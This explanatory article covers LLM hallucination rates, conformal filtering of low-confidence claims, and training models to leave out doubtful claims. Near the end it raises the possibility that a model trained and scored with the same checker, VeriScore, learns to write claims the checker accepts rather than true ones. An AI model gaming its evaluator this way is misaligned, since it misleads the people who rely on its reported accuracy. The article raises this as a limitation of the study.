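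A model's knowledge can increase while its caution decreases. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but guessed more, and the two changes cancelled out. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%.

A model's hallucination rate can rise without the model becoming worse at judging its own knowledge. As a model learns more, a larger share of the questions it still gets wrong may be ones for which it has a plausible but false answer, rather than no idea at all. This fits the finding by She and colleagues that confidence is least useful on the hardest questions, although none of these figures shows which kind of error remains.

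Difficult questions do not always lead to wrong answers, however. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so when it can't answer correctly, it nearly always declines or gives a partly correct answer. But it also answers fewer questions correctly. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, and the lowest of them scores 64, so Gemini's accuracy can be at most about 66%. That is at least 13 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the best version of Claude. We can't tell from the published figures how many of those answers Gemini knew but declined to give, and how many it didn't know. A low hallucination rate can also come from declining almost everything, and the next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

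## Can confidence scores be used to remove the wrong claims?

If false claims tend to have lower confidence than true ones, a program can delete the claims below a confidence threshold before anyone reads the answer. Choosing the threshold is difficult because one that is too low leaves errors in and one that is too high removes most of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed setting it with conformal prediction, an older statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit how often a program makes mistakes.

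### How conformal filtering works

1. **Mark.** Researchers collect n answers, split them into claims, attach a confidence to each claim and mark it true or false.
2. **Find each answer's threshold.** For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. If the program keeps only claims above the threshold, this is the highest confidence of any false claim, or 0 if there are none.
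3. **Sort.** They put the n thresholds in order and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where a is the share of answers that may contain an error.
4. **Filter.** In every new answer, the program keeps only the claims with confidence above that threshold.

Suppose the Tay-Sachs paragraph is one of the marked answers. The table gives six of its claims with invented confidence scores.

| Claim | Confidence | Verdict |
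|---|---|---|
| HEXA is the mutated gene | 0.95 | True |
| HEXA codes for the alpha subunit | 0.90 | True |
| The disease damages the nervous system | 0.85 | True |
| Hexosamine builds up in the cells | 0.70 | False |
| The disease is rare | 0.65 | True |
| The enzyme breaks down hexosamine | 0.60 | False |

This answer's threshold is 0.70. It removes both false claims, but also the true claim that the disease is rare.

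With 99 marked answers and a = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the filter uses the 90th smallest threshold. A new answer also has an unknown threshold that would remove all its false claims. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the thresholds are ranked from lowest to highest. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the filter's threshold, so the filter removes every false claim.

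The method guarantees that at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim, on average over questions like those used to set the threshold. The average is also taken over the possible sets of 99 answers that the researchers could have marked. The true share varies between these sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so for any one set it could easily be 87%.

A 90% guarantee needs at least nine marked answers, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer, the rank is higher than the number of marked answers, and the only safe rule is to delete every claim.

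The confidence scores do not have to be calibrated, because the filter depends only on how they rank the claims. Halving every score would halve the threshold too, and the filter would keep the same claims. If false claims don't rank below true ones, the guarantee still holds, but the filter has to delete many more true claims.

The target is also strict, because a single false claim makes the whole answer a failure. If each claim in a 20-claim answer had an independent 98% chance of being true, only 67% of answers would be free of errors.

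### How much of the answer is left?

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets by hand. They mainly measured confidence in a claim by its consistency with five further sampled answers. Between 25% and 30% of GPT-4's biographies had no false claims. Removing low-confidence claims raised this to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. In the biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, the filter removed his date of birth and three nominations for a literary award but kept the outline of his career. On Google search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points.

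Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested filtering on GPT-3.5's answers to MedLFQA, the collection of health questions from patients and the public. In each of 100 trials, they set the threshold with 2,354 answers and tested it on 500 others. With a 90% target and answer consistency as the confidence score, the filter kept only 24% of the claims. A trained combination of four confidence measures raised this to 39%.

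They also tried setting a minimum amount of text to keep instead of a fixed guarantee. For each question, their program chooses a guarantee low enough that the filter should keep at least 70% of the claims. One question asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee would have removed nearly all of the four-sentence answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the test questions, the guarantees ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were free of errors. The reader therefore gets most of the answer and a calibrated probability that it contains no errors, but isn't told which claims might be wrong.

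Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that a guarantee that is lowered to keep more text is unsuitable for high-stakes uses. They keep the target fixed and try to improve the confidence scores. Their method takes a weighted average of three models' estimates of the probability that a claim is true, using Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3.

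It also changes how the filter chooses claims. The filter sorts them from most to least confident and keeps a running product of their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80 give running products of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74. If the threshold set from the marked answers were 0.9, the filter would keep the first three claims. The product estimates the chance that all the claims kept so far are true, which is closer to what the guarantee requires than the confidence of any single claim.

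The table compares this method with the two earlier ones on 2,000 answers from each of three sets. WikiBio contains biographies, and ExpertQA contains questions from professionals in 32 fields. Each cell gives the share of filtered answers with no false claim, followed by the share of claims kept.

| Question set | Target | Mohri and Hashimoto's method | Cherian and colleagues' method, with a fixed target | Three-model method |
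|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 80% | 80% / 6% | 81% / 56% | 80% / 71% |
| MedLFQA | 90% | 90% / 2% | 90% / 31% | 90% / 50% |
| MedLFQA | 95% | 95% / 1% | 95% / 18% | 95% / 30% |
| WikiBio | 80% | 81% / 2% | 79% / 19% | 81% / 43% |
| WikiBio | 90% | 90% / 1% | 89% / 11% | 90% / 25% |
| WikiBio | 95% | 95% / 1% | 93% / 6% | 95% / 13% |
| ExpertQA | 80% | 91% / 13% | 85% / 18% | 80% / 45% |
| ExpertQA | 90% | 91% / 13% | 85% / 17% | 90% / 15% |
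| ExpertQA | 95% | 91% / 13% | 85% / 17% | 95% / 10% |

The three-model method met every target and usually kept the most claims. The 15% for ExpertQA is probably a misprint, because the method kept 21% or 22% in each of the three subject groups that make up the set. With a 90% guarantee, the method still removed half of the claims on MedLFQA and more than three-quarters on ExpertQA.

The size of the improvement is less certain. In this comparison, the original method kept 2% of claims on MedLFQA, but Cherian and colleagues had kept 24% with a similar confidence measure. The older methods may therefore have been at a disadvantage. They also missed the 95% target on ExpertQA, which should not happen when the guarantee's conditions hold. Perhaps many false claims had the highest possible score, so no threshold the program considered could remove them.

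An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. MedLFQA answers have about 17 claims on average, so keeping 2% leaves roughly one claim for every three answers. Most of the original method's filtered answers must therefore have been empty, and its 90% reliability is weak evidence that the rest were free of errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that high targets often lead to empty or uninformative answers. They recommend also reporting how many answers still contain a claim, how many of those are free of errors, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

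### Why the guarantee can fail for one group of questions

Suppose 80% of questions are about common illnesses and 20% are about rare ones. After filtering, 95% of the answers about common illnesses are free of errors, but only 70% of those about rare illnesses are. The overall share is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the filter meets its 90% target. However, 30% of the answers about rare illnesses still contain errors, which is three times the 10% the target allows.

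Noh and colleagues sorted MedLFQA answers into three risk groups, using features that might indicate errors, such as length, numbers and words like "always". They first used a single threshold for removing claims, with the target that 80% of answers would be free of errors. The result was 84% for low-risk answers but only 73% for high-risk ones. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group, and it brought all three groups within a percentage point of the target.

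In Cherian and colleagues' test on biographies, a single threshold gave less reliable results for people whose Wikipedia pages have few readers. To make the results equally reliable, their method had to keep more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Specialist facts are probably more like the obscure biographies, so a filter that is equally reliable across topics would tend to remove more of the claims that specialists need.

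Separate thresholds help only with the groups that researchers think to define, and each group needs its own marked answers. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small program to adjust the threshold to the wording of each question (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*). With a single threshold, reliability was above the target for answers about inventions and below it for answers about landmarks. The adjustment brought both close to the target, but the formal guarantee still covers only the average. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

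### What happens when the questions change

The argument about the 100 places requires the new question to be of the same kind as the marked ones. Under domain shift, the new answer's threshold may be more likely to fall in the top ten places, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

Noh and colleagues set thresholds on the easier MedLFQA questions and applied them to the harder ones. With a target of 80% of filtered answers free of errors, only 65% to 77% were, depending on which of the three risk groups they were in. With a 90% target, the range was 82% to 88%. Both sets of questions were medical, so the shortfall could well be larger when thresholds set on trivia are applied to biomedicine. If a model is as confident on biomedicine as on trivia but wrong far more often, as Band and colleagues' Llama 2 model probably was, those thresholds will let many more false claims through.

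A partial remedy is to give more weight to the marked answers that most resemble the new ones. With a 90% target, this brought the three groups to between 89% and 94%, but in two of them the share of claims kept fell from over 50% to about 30%. The correction doesn't need marks for the new answers, but it needs similar answers among the old ones. A collection of marked trivia answers, for example, may contain nothing that resembles an answer about drug interactions. The correction also assumes that similar answers are equally likely to contain errors.

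Marking new answers in the specialist field would restore the guarantee. But if confidence scores in that field separate true claims from false ones no better than chance, as She and colleagues found on their specialist questions, the filter would have to delete almost every claim to meet a high target.

### Who decides which claims are false?

The guarantee covers whatever the marker counts as false. Mohri and Hashimoto marked the claims themselves, using Google. In the MedLFQA experiments, GPT-3.5 judged whether the reference answer supported each claim, and GPT-4 had written most of the reference answers.

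The 90% on MedLFQA therefore means that 90% of filtered answers contain no claim that GPT-3.5 would reject when given the reference. If the reference leaves out a true claim, GPT-3.5 may count it as false, which makes the filter stricter than necessary. If GPT-3.5 accepts a false claim, the filter can keep it without lowering the measured reliability. Suppose 900 of 1,000 filtered answers pass, but 50 of those contain an error that GPT-3.5 missed. The real share of error-free answers would be 85%, assuming the other 100 each contain an error.

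Errors like these are plausible because a much newer model missed most of the errors that clinicians confirmed in MedExpert. Marking more answers in the same way would not help, because it would only make the threshold a more precise estimate of what GPT-3.5 accepts.

ExpertQA is a better test because the professionals who wrote the questions also judged the answers. The three-model method met its targets there too, which shows that filtering can work with human labels in specialised fields. But only one expert judged each sentence, often without being sure. The method also kept far fewer claims than on MedLFQA, and the two datasets differ in too many ways to show whether stricter marking was the cause.

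### Training a model to leave out doubtful claims

Filtering deletes parts of a model's answers but leaves the model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to make only claims that are likely to be correct. *Only Say What You Know* applies a version of this approach, called calibration-aware generation, to models that reason before they answer.

The researchers first had each model reason about and answer 5,000 questions from Reddit. VeriScore checked the claims in each reasoning step against search results, and steps with enough supported claims were labelled "reliable". GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers to leave out or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. The researchers then trained each model to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer by itself. They trained three of the smaller models further to imitate a larger model that had already completed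 this first round of training.

The table gives average results before and after training on five sets of questions, again scored with VeriScore.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 → 64.1 | 63.2 → 72.2 | 55.8 → 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1 → 65.0 | 75.0 → 73.1 | 60.6 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 → 69.7 | 79.4 → 76.8 | 65.6 → 70.6 |
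| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 |

Precision rose by 7 to 10 points for every model. Recall fell slightly for the Qwen3 models, although their answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Recall doesn't count supported claims beyond a target number, so answers can lose details without lowering it. Training models to decline questions they were likely to get wrong did much worse. It cut Qwen3 8B's F1 from 65.6 to 30.2, because a refusal also loses the claims the model would have got right.

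The labels seem to influence what the models write. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. On biographies, giving a model documents helped far more than this training did. Qwen3 14B's F1 rose from 43.5 to 54.7 with the training, to 87.6 with documents alone and to 89.9 with both. On FAVA, a set of questions that need detailed factual answers, the training helped more than documents did for two of the three models tested.

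Unlike filtering, this training comes with no guarantee. At a precision of 72.5%, more than a quarter of the claims lack support, so most long answers would probably contain at least one unsupported claim. Precision is a percentage of claims, so these figures can't be compared directly with a 90% target for error-free answers. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore marks as supported.

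All five test sets consist of everyday requests, biographies and other factual questions that are not aimed at specialists. The results therefore don't show whether a model can learn to recognise its own doubtful claims in medicine or law. Repeating the training in these fields would require reliable labels for thousands of reasoning steps. If an automatic checker supplied the labels but missed most medical errors, the model would learn to mark many false steps as reliable.
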